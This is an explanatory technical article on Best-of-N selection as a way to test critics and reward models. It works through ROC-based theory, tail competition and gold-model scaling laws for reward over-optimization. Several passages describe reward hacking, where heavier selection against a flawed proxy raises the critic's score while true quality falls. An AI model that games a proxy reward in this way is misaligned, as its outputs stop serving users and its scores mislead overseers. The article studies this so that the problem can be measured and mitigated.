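# Best-of-N Selection as a Test of Critics, and How It Differs from Test-Time Scaling

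## Best-of-N selection and the critics it tests

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Researchers also use the procedure to test the second model. Its scores alone determine which answer the user receives, so the quality of that answer is evidence about the quality of the scores.

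The model that writes the answers is the policy, also called the actor or generator. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action can be a whole answer, a single message or a single token (a word or piece of a word).

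In Best-of-N selection, the critic is the model that scores the candidates, or at least ranks them. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses the word differently, for a model that writes advice to a coding agent every five or ten steps, and that kind of advice cannot rank candidates.

### A small coding task

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tasks in which a model writes a Python function for a simulated user who leaves out important details. The model has up to ten rounds to ask about them, and earns a reward of 1 if its code passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

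A smaller task of the same shape is enough to explain the vocabulary. A librarian wants a function that computes the fine on an overdue book, but does not mention that the first three days are free or that the fine stops growing at ten euros. The policy may send two questions before it submits its code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it opens the conversation in one of three ways:

| Opening move | How often the policy makes it | Chance of final success (Q) | Advantage |
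| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about free days and upper limits | 40% | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Asks what to name the function | 40% | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Submits code at once | 20% | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected final reward if the policy takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. The value of the situation, V(s), is the average of those Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. Asking about the name does no direct harm, but it uses up one of two questions, so its advantage is negative. All these numbers depend on the policy, and one that wrote better code would gain more from the same question.

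The developer sees only a finished conversation and a 1 or a 0, not this table. Working out which messages helped and which did harm is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as conversations get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a set-up on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Some common training methods give every token in such an episode the same advantage, so one bad tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions that followed.

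### Kinds of critic

A critic that could fill in the table's last column would solve the problem. Several kinds of model attempt this or something close to it.

A reward model assigns a text a numerical score for quality. Developers often train it on comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

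An outcome reward model scores the final result, which in the library task is the submitted function. A process reward model also scores the intermediate steps, such as each question to the librarian. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), outcome rewards are fairly easy to construct, especially when the right answer is known, but they give no guidance on intermediate steps, whereas process rewards do but are harder to learn.

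An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. It needs no special training, but Lambert (2025) still classifies it as part of reward modeling in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A value function predicts the final reward from a given point onward, so its target is V or Q. This prediction can differ from a judgment of whether a step is correct. The question about free days is a sensible step whichever policy asks it, but its Q-value is close to zero if the policy cannot write the code afterwards.

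Zhang cautions that all these models output predictions, or proxies, until someone calibrates them against what happens when the policy actually continues from the same point with a different action. Best-of-N is an easy way to run roughly that kind of check.

### From candidates to a curve

For a prompt x the procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample N candidates y₁, …, y_N from the policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
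2. Compute the critic score r(x, yᵢ) of each.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest critic score.
4. Carry it out (send the message, run the code, show the summary to a reader) and record the true score, meaning the measure one actually cares about.

Steps 1 to 3 are Best-of-N, and step 4 uses it to measure the critic. Averaging the true score over many prompts gives one point, and repeating this for several values of N gives the Best-of-N curve. At N = 1 the critic has only one response to pick, so every critic's curve starts at the policy's average true score.

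In the library task, let a critic pick the opening move only and leave the rest of the conversation to the policy. The chance of final success is then:

| N | Critic that ranks by Q | Random choice | Critic with the order reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The reversed critic is not far-fetched. A judge that favors long, code-filled messages would produce something like it.

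Random selection is the natural baseline for any such curve, and the ceiling is oracle selection, which picks the candidate with the highest true score. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the oracle's result is pass@N, the share of tasks on which at least one of the N candidates is right. Recovery is the share of the gap between the random and oracle scores that a critic closes.

### Three uses of one procedure

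A critic for coding agents from the makers of OpenHands, an open agent platform, has served all three purposes of Best-of-N. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the critic on records of real programming sessions.

The most familiar purpose of Best-of-N is to improve answers in use. The group took eight attempts at each task in a version of SWE-bench and looked at the 148 tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed. A random pick passed 57.9% of the time and the critic's pick 73.8%. Oracle selection would have scored 100%, since every one of these tasks had at least one passing attempt, so the critic recovered about 38% of the gap between random and oracle selection. This use of Best-of-N is a form of test-time scaling, which means improving a system's results in use by spending more computation on each task. Schweisthal,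 Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that a larger N can amplify the critic's errors, and they offer statistical rules for choosing N from logged data.

Best-of-N can also produce training data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled K outputs per prompt, kept the one its reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy on the results. For several versions, this was the only reinforcement-style training the chat model received. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses "rejection sampling" as a synonym for Best-of-N, while Lambert uses it for the version that ends in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tried a looser variant, ranking work from many different sessions and training on the highest-ranked work. Their agent then solved 239 of 500 tasks, up from 233, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

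Best-of-N selection can also measure the critic, if the experimenter holds the policy, prompts and candidates fixed and changes only the critic. Any gap between two curves at the same N is then due to the critics or to sampling noise. When Wang and colleagues gave the same eight attempts to a critic trained only on benchmark-style data, its picks passed 45.6% of the time, 12 points below random selection. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same design on a larger scale, with 20 reward models each choosing among 16 responses per prompt.

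Both the true score and the source of the candidates need watching. The true score sometimes comes from another model, as in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), where two off-the-shelf reward models graded the responses that the critics under test had picked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) draws its candidates from 20 different models and some human writers. It mostly tests whether a critic can find one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%, and N never changes. This gives a useful accuracy figure for a prepared set of answers, but it does not show what happens as one policy supplies more candidates.

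In a conversation, two critics choose from the same candidates only until their choices first differ. If the critics pick every message, not just the opening one, and they disagree at the first turn, the librarian receives different questions and gives different replies. The same policy then writes candidates for two different conversations.

### ROUGE and three reward models

Testing a critic by selecting outputs with it dates back at least to OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The team compared reward models trained on human comparisons with ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries at the time, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person.

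One way to test a metric is to count how often it agrees with people about which of two summaries is better. ROUGE agreed with the team's paid labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models. On summaries from models already trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time. A metric that seems adequate for average summaries can therefore be useless for comparing better ones.

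The team therefore also tested what happens when one optimizes against a metric. They sampled N summaries of each post, with N up to 2,048, from a supervised policy with 1.3 billion parameters. They then used each of four critics to pick the best one: ROUGE, their two final reward models, and an earlier reward model trained on about three-quarters as much data. The true score was how often labelers preferred the selected summary to the one the post's author had written.

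They conceded that Best-of-N was inefficient but used it because it is simple and unaffected by monotonic changes of scale. Doubling every critic score, or replacing each with its exponential, leaves the candidates in the same order, so the same one wins. This matters because the critics use different scales. ROUGE is a fraction between 0 and 1, while a reward model's output has no natural zero or upper limit. Scale would have mattered in reinforcement learning, because the team's training objective subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, and doubling the reward would have halved the penalty's relative weight.

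Selection by ROUGE peaked at a smaller N than selection by any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower rate of human preference. It also got worse much faster after its peak. When the true score falls while the critic's score rises, this is called over-optimization. It can happen with reward models too because, as OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* explains, they are only a proxy for human preferences.

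The comparison favored the reward models in some respects. Labelers on the same project supplied both the reward models' training data and the final judgments. The training comparisons for the two final models included summaries that an earlier reward model had selected from the same policy, with N as high as 512, so these critics, unlike ROUGE, had been trained on the kind of output that heavy selection produces. ROUGE is still a poor guide to what people like, but these advantages make it hard to generalize the size of the gap to other reward models.

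Unlike the reward models, ROUGE needs a human-written reference summary to score a candidate, so nobody could use it to pick summaries of a new post, which has no reference yet. The reference is training-time information, meaning that the experimenter has it but the policy in use does not. The reward models needed only the post and the candidate, so their curves described a method someone could have deployed, though it required generating up to 2,048 summaries to deliver one. Zhou and colleagues later drew curves for coding critics that read the reference solution, and a critic with that access had the best curve. What a rising Best-of-N curve implies about the critic is therefore a separate question from what, if anything, it implies about a system that has to work without the answer.

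## What the mathematics says a Best-of-N curve measures

For a single prompt, let t(y) be the true score of a candidate y, and let r(y) be its critic score. Draw N candidates independently from the policy and call the one with the highest critic score ŷ. The height of the Best-of-N curve at N is

V_N = E[t(ŷ)],

where E stands for an average over all the sets of N candidates that the policy might produce.

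The floor is the expected true score of random selection, which is V₁ at every N. The ceiling is the expected true score of oracle selection, O_N = E[max t(yᵢ)]. If each answer is either right or wrong and the policy is right with probability p, the floor is p and the ceiling is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because the oracle fails only when all N candidates are wrong.

In this notation,

recovery = (V_N − V₁) / (O_N − V₁).

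It is 0 for random selection, 1 for the oracle, and negative for a critic that does worse than chance. The denominator is zero on a prompt where the policy is always right or always wrong, so it makes sense to average the three curves over prompts before taking the ratio.

### A pass/fail critic

Suppose the policy solves a problem 30% of the time and the critic outputs only "pass" or "fail". The critic passes 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Best-of-N then picks one candidate at random from those that passed, or from all N if none did.

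Out of 100 candidates, 30 are correct, and 27 of those pass. The other 70 are wrong, and 14 of those pass. So 41 candidates pass and 27 of the 41 are correct, which is a precision of 65.9%. Among the 59 that fail, only 3 are correct (5.1%). The chance that all N candidates fail is 0.59^N, so

V_N = (1 − 0.59^N) × 0.659 + 0.59^N × 0.051.

| N | Critic | Oracle | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
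| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | – |
| 2 | 44.7% | 51.0% | 70% |
| 4 | 58.5% | 76.0% | 62% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 94.2% | 54% |
| 16 | 65.8% | 99.7% | 51% |

Accuracy levels off at the critic's precision as N grows. By N = 16 the pool almost certainly contains a candidate that the critic passed, but the critic can't choose among the candidates it passed. More sampling adds more of these candidates, and about a third of them are wrong. The oracle needs only one correct candidate, so the ceiling keeps rising, and recovery falls from 62% at N = 4 to 51% at N = 16 even though accuracy rises and the critic is the same. A recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without its N, and two critics' figures are comparable only at the same N and on the same prompts.

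### Only the order within a prompt counts

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" points out that rescaling all the critic's scores leaves the curve unchanged. The curve also stays the same if a different increasing function is applied to the scores on each prompt. Subtracting V(s) from each Q-value is one such function, so a critic that outputs Q-values has the same curve as one that outputs the matching advantages.

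The curve therefore also does not show whether scores are calibrated (whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time) or comparable between prompts. A model could predict the difficulty of every problem perfectly and still have a flat curve if it gave all answers to the same problem the same score.

To see what N does, replace each critic score by its rank u, the share of the policy's answers to that prompt that the critic scores lower. If there are no ties, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of N ranks has probability density N·u^(N−1). Let m(u) be the average true score of the answers at rank u. Then

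V_N = ∫₀¹ m(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) derives this formula for the case where the true score itself does the selecting, and the same reasoning covers any other critic. The function m(u) depends on the policy and the critic, while N only sets the weights. The top tenth of the critic's ranking has 10% of the weight at N = 1, 34% at N = 4, 81% at N = 16 and 99.9% at N = 64. A critic that ranks mediocre answers well but is unreliable in its top 1% will therefore look good at N = 4 and poor at N = 500.

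*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that the selected candidate's average critic rank is N/(N+1) for any critic without ties, including one that outputs random numbers. A rise in the critic's own scores for the selected answers is therefore no evidence of quality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the selecting critic is also the judge, the selected answer beats a fresh one from the policy at most N/(N+1) of the time. At N = 16 that limit is 94%, and a critic that outputs random numbers would also reach it.

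A Best-of-N curve depends on the policy as well as the critic, so the curves for two policies can cross even when the critic is perfect. Wang and Ying compared an image generator with versions of it trained further by reinforcement learning. They selected among up to 128 images per prompt using the evaluation score itself, which made the critic perfect. On GenEval2, a test of images that combine several requested objects, one trained version scored higher than the original at N = 1 (0.235 against 0.180) but lower at N = 128 (0.666 against 0.685). Training had improved typical images but made the best ones slightly worse.

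### The ROC curve

For right-or-wrong tasks, an exact formula links a critic's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to its Best-of-N curve. Choosing a threshold turns any scoring critic into a pass/fail critic. Let F be the share of wrong answers that clear the threshold (the false positive rate) and T the share of correct answers that do (the true positive rate). Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the ROC curve, T(F), from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For random scores, the curve is the diagonal. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

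Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for one prompt, Best-of-N accuracy depends only on p and the ROC curve:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Here ψ(F) is the chance that a fresh candidate scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate scores highest. Any of the N candidates could be the one that scores highest, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. The other N − 1 must all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1), and the integral averages this over the wrong candidate's score.

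At N = 2 the expression reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC, so recovery is 2 × AUROC − 1 whatever the value of p. The pass/fail critic above has an AUROC of 0.85, which is why its recovery is 70%.

At very large N only the start of the ROC curve matters, where the threshold is so strict that almost no wrong answers get through. If T′(0) is the slope there, accuracy tends to

p·T′(0) / (p·T′(0) + 1 − p).

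The pass/fail critic's ROC curve starts with slope 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the formula gives a limit of 65.9%, which is the critic's precision. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

The theorem also shows when over-optimization can occur. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of correctness, accuracy never falls as N grows. Accuracy can fall only if wrong answers are relatively more common in some range of high scores than at lower scores.

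### Why small N does not predict large N

AUROC determines the start of the Best-of-N curve, and the ROC curve's slope at the origin determines the end. These two quantities can be almost unrelated. All three critics in the next table have an AUROC of 0.85, and p is again 0.3.

| The critic passes | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of correct answers, no wrong ones | 45% | 65% | 98% | 100% |
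| 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong ones | 45% | 58% | 66% | 66% |
| All correct answers, 30% of wrong ones | 45% | 55% | 59% | 59% |

These critics are indistinguishable at N = 2. By N = 16, the one that misses nearly a third of the correct answers is far ahead, because it never accepts a wrong one, and missing a correct answer matters little when the other samples are likely to include another.

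Dorner and colleagues prove a general result about any critic whose accuracy tends to a limit below 100% as N grows. However large the N up to which its accuracy has been measured, there are other critics whose curves match the measured part as closely as one likes, including one whose accuracy tends to 0% and one whose accuracy tends to 100%. Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out a decline, but accuracy beyond the measured part could still stay flat or rise by any amount up to 100%.

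They also checked the theory on real models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and had Qwen3 and Llama models grade them from 0 to 10. The accuracy predicted from the estimated ROC curves closely matched that of simulated Best-of-N. On one question, the critics were almost indistinguishable up to N = 3 and then separated. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter critic and a 32-billion-parameter critic likewise performed alike at small N, with a noticeable gap at larger N.

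The theorem applies to one prompt at a time, and pooling answers from different prompts into a single ROC curve can be badly misleading. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest. A critic that scores every answer 0.9 on the easy problems and 0.1 on the hard ones has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but its Best-of-N curve is flat at 50% because it gives all answers to the same problem the same score.

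### Stopping at the first good answer

Dorner and colleagues compare Best-of-N with drawing candidates one at a time and returning the first whose score clears a threshold. They call this rejection sampling, in a different sense from the ones above. Its accuracy is the critic's precision at that threshold. With the pass/fail critic, it reaches 65.9% after an average of 1/0.41 ≈ 2.4 candidates, while Best-of-N reaches 65.0% with eight. Best-of-N uses computation on further candidates even when the first already has the critic's top score.

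They prove that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as Best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, and that both approach the same accuracy as that number grows. Their experiments on GSM8K and the harder MATH500 agreed with this. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, but the advantage vanished at larger ones. In practice, rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the number of candidates it needs varies from prompt to prompt. It also has a drawback as a test of a critic. It uses a single threshold for all prompts, so the result depends on how comparable the critic's scores are between prompts, a problem Best-of-N avoids.

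### Tail competition

The slope of the ROC curve at the origin is hard to measure because it depends on the few answers with the highest scores. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study these top scores by making assumptions about how scores are distributed. Among N candidates, about pN are correct and (1 − p)N are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the correct candidates exceeds the highest among the wrong ones, so at large N the winner depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

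The direction of the first step, from N = 1 to N = 2, depends on whether a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The eventual direction depends on the tails. Together they give four phases:

| First step | Accuracy at very large N | Typical shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Tends to 100% | Steady improvement |
| Down | Tends to 100% | Decline, then recovery |
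| Up | Tends to 0% | Improvement, then decline |
| Down | Tends to 0% | Steady decline |

The phase in which accuracy improves and then declines is over-optimization, which the paper calls reward hacking. In a borderline case, accuracy settles somewhere in between.

Suppose both groups have normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. The highest of N such scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). The standard deviation multiplies a term that keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins even if its mean is lower. Over-optimization occurs when μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

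N₀ = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

N₀ is extremely sensitive to the spreads of the two score distributions. If correct answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, N₀ is about 3,000 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 and about 7 when it is 2.

With normal distributions, the borderline case requires correct and wrong answers to have identical score distributions, so Yano and colleagues expect it to be very rare. That expectation seems too strong for critics in general. If an LLM judge that grades from 0 to 10 sometimes gives a 10 to wrong answers as well as to correct ones, accuracy levels off at the fraction of answers graded 10 that are correct, as it does for the pass/fail critic.

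The scaling laws describe how quickly accuracy approaches 100%, if it does. The oracle's error, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.3, every ten additional candidates divide it by about 35. With normal scores and a ratio k = σ_c/σ_w above 1, the critic's error shrinks roughly as 1/N^(k²−1), apart from factors that change more slowly. (The main text gives the exponent as 2(k − 1), from an approximation that an appendix replaces.) For k = 1.2, ten times as many candidates reduce the power-law part by a factor of less than three. If the spreads are equal, the error falls more slowly than any power of N. A steep pass@N curve is therefore a poor predictor of a real critic's accuracy on the same candidates.

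To test the theory, the group used six reward models to score an existing collection of mathematics and programming responses, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy. Correct answers had the higher mean score on 89% of problem instances. On 71%, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the larger variance, which is the condition for over-optimization. The share of real curves that turn down at a practical N may differ from 71%, because the turning point may be at a much larger N and the normal distribution fits the scores only roughly. For one of the reward models, 45% of the correct-answer distributions and 23% of the wrong-answer ones passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality.

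They also propose a warning criterion that needs no correctness labels. After each new candidate, the method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far, treating the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as wrong. Sampling stops if the "wrong" group has the wider spread and the estimated N₀ is no larger than the number of candidates drawn. The rule never stops sampling before 32 candidates, because the approximation is unreliable for small samples.

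The stopping rule helped somewhat. With a reward model from the RewardBench 2 team, on the problems where over-optimization occurred, accuracy fell from 19.0% at N = 32 to 5.7% at N = 8,192. With the rule it was 11.6%, so less than half of the loss was prevented. Over all problems, accuracy at the largest budget was 35.0% with the rule and 34.3% without it, and the rule saved 32% of the samples. For three other reward models, the rule saved 21–28% of the samples and hardly changed overall accuracy.

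Without early stopping, accuracy collapsed on the over-optimized problems, but the average hid this because accuracy over all problems rose from 31.5% to 34.3% between N = 32 and N = 8,192. The rule fails when wrong answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, because it identifies them as the correct group. It then never gives a warning, although accuracy falls from the start.

### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

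The usual method is to draw one pool of M candidates per prompt, score each once, and average the result of Best-of-N over every subset of size N. This avoids the waste of drawing fresh candidates for every value of N. *WebGPT* (2021), on a question-answering system that browses the web, describes this estimator for reward-model scores, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives it for right-or-wrong answers.

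Nobody has to enumerate the subsets. Sort the pool from the highest critic score to the lowest, and let tᵢ be the true score of the candidate in place i. That candidate wins a subset when the subset contains it and N − 1 candidates from the M − i below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is

V̂_N = Σᵢ tᵢ · C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N).

With M = 4 and N = 2, the weights on the four candidates, ranked from the critic's highest score to its lowest, are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. If those candidates are wrong, right, right and wrong, the estimated Best-of-N accuracy is 50% for N = 1, 50% for N = 2, 25% for N = 3 and 0% for N = 4.

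The estimate is unbiased because any N candidates from an independently drawn pool have the same distribution as N fresh ones, as Schweisthal and colleagues prove. This assumes that a candidate's score does not depend on the rest of the pool, which may be false for a judge that compares candidates with each other. The estimate can still be imprecise, especially at N = M, where it rests on a single candidate for each prompt. All the points on the curve reuse the same pool, so the curve can be smooth even when the error is large. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions under written rules, applies the formula to pools of 16 and estimates the uncertainty by leaving out groups of related prompts in turn. Its random baseline is the mean of the pool at every N, so any rise with N comes from the critic.

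Ties need care, especially with pass/fail critics. The fair way to break them is to choose at random among the tied candidates. If E candidates in the pool score no higher than a tied group and L score strictly lower, Schweisthal and colleagues count C(E, N) − C(L, N) subsets of size N in which the group supplies the winner. Each of these subsets contributes the group's average true score. For example, if 4 of 10 candidates pass and N = 2, a passing candidate wins in 45 − 15 = 30 of the 45 subsets. *RGDT-Bench* breaks ties by the original order of the responses, which is harmless if that order is unrelated to quality.

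Dorner and colleagues show that breaking ties at random connects neighboring points on the ROC curve with a straight line. If the underlying curve is concave, the line lies below it, so rounding a good critic's scores to a few grades can only lower its Best-of-N accuracy. If a critic's highest scores are misleading, rounding might raise its accuracy.

The true score must also be separate from the scores used to select the winner. Selection favors candidates that the critic overrates, so the winner's critic score tends to be too high. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on different data, to evaluate the selected answers. That model's scores predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, though the paper predicts that they would become too optimistic at larger N. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) likewise uses separate models in the pool formula, one to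 rank the candidates and another to supply tᵢ.

Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study the case in which the scores used to select a winner and evaluate it come from a single noisy judge, which has scored each candidate K times. If selection uses J of each candidate's scores, an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected judge score is possible only when J is less than K. If selection uses all K, one more score of the winner from the same judge provides an unbiased estimate.

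### Distance from the policy

Some papers plot the true score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy rather than against N. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if they are identical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimization has taken place, and uses the expected true score to measure how well that optimization worked. KL divergence also lets Best-of-N and reinforcement learning be plotted on the same axis.

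The standard formula follows from the rank density. Before selection the ranks have density 1, and afterwards they have density N·u^(N−1). The divergence between these is

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. It is 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 6.63 at N = 2,048. The critic does not appear in the formula, so by this measure a good critic and a random one move equally far from the policy.

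Several papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound. It is accurate when the critic gives no two different answers the same score and repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when N²δ is far below 1. Long texts usually meet this condition because any particular paragraph is very improbable, but short answers often do not. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the policy's probability of the selected answer.

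*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and adds bounds for other divergences. For example, swapping the two distributions gives a bound of N − 1 − log N, or 12.2 at N = 16. This is large because Best-of-N almost never returns the answers that the critic ranks lowest.

In the library task, the policy chooses among only three opening moves. If a critic always selects the best one, which the policy makes 40% of the time, the divergence from the policy is at most −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. Ties also limit the divergence. The pass/fail critic passes 41% of candidates, so its divergence never exceeds −log 0.41 ≈ 0.89, about half of what the formula gives at N = 16. For a stricter critic that passed 21%, the limit would be 1.56. N is therefore the safer horizontal axis for short actions and coarse scores.

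## Experiments in which the true value of every candidate is known

The formulas above all require the true score of every candidate, which is expensive to obtain for most tasks. A pool of 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts contains 100,000 answers, which few research groups would pay people to read. Some researchers therefore work in settings where they can compute the true score instead of paying for human judgments. Either a formula gives the exact value of each action, or a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and its score is defined as the true score. The researchers can then plot the critic score and the true score of the selected candidates together as N grows.

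### A gold model in place of people

The classic study of this kind is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a gold model with 6 billion parameters. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each critic, by Best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

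The critic score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and let R be the gain in gold score over that policy's average.

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β measures how strongly the critic's errors counteract this improvement as d grows. Both values come from fitting the data and vary by method and critic. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

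The Best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which the divergence formula converts to about N = 150. The gain falls to 0.53 by N = 60,000.

The group chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000. It then accurately predicted the results of an experiment up to N = 60,000. The extrapolation was smaller than the increase in N suggests, because a sixtyfold increase in N raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

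Simple random error in the critic would not explain the fall. Suppose the critic score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If an answer's critic score is r above average, its expected gold score is above average by

r × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold score then rises more slowly than the critic score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike those in the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a critic may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

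Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence from the original policy than Best-of-N did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the group plotted gold score against critic score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger critics and more comparisons

With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the critics got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. With smaller critics, the gold score peaked at a lower value and at a smaller divergence. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

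Critics of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. Above this threshold, more data gave higher gold scores, but Gao and colleagues could not relate α and β to the amount of data as cleanly as they had to critic size.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the gold-model design with N up to 12,500 and several critics at once. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, selecting by the critics' average score still led to over-optimization. The study found no over-optimization when selecting by the lowest score any critic gave, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement between critics. This fits the explanation above, since separately trained critics are more likely to disagree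 about unfamiliar answers.

### The 2026 law for comparison data

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing formula. The achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

M is the number of comparisons in the critic's training data. K is the KL-divergence budget, the furthest the optimized policy may move from the original. Other papers use K for the number of candidates, but here a Best-of-N experiment with N candidates has a K of about log N − 1.

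The theory treats the true scores of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Staying within the budget K limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data set a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the critic has no information about any others, so picking one of those gives only an average result. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2M normal draws, which grows as √(log M). If only a fraction p of responses is relevant to any one prompt, the full bound is

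gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

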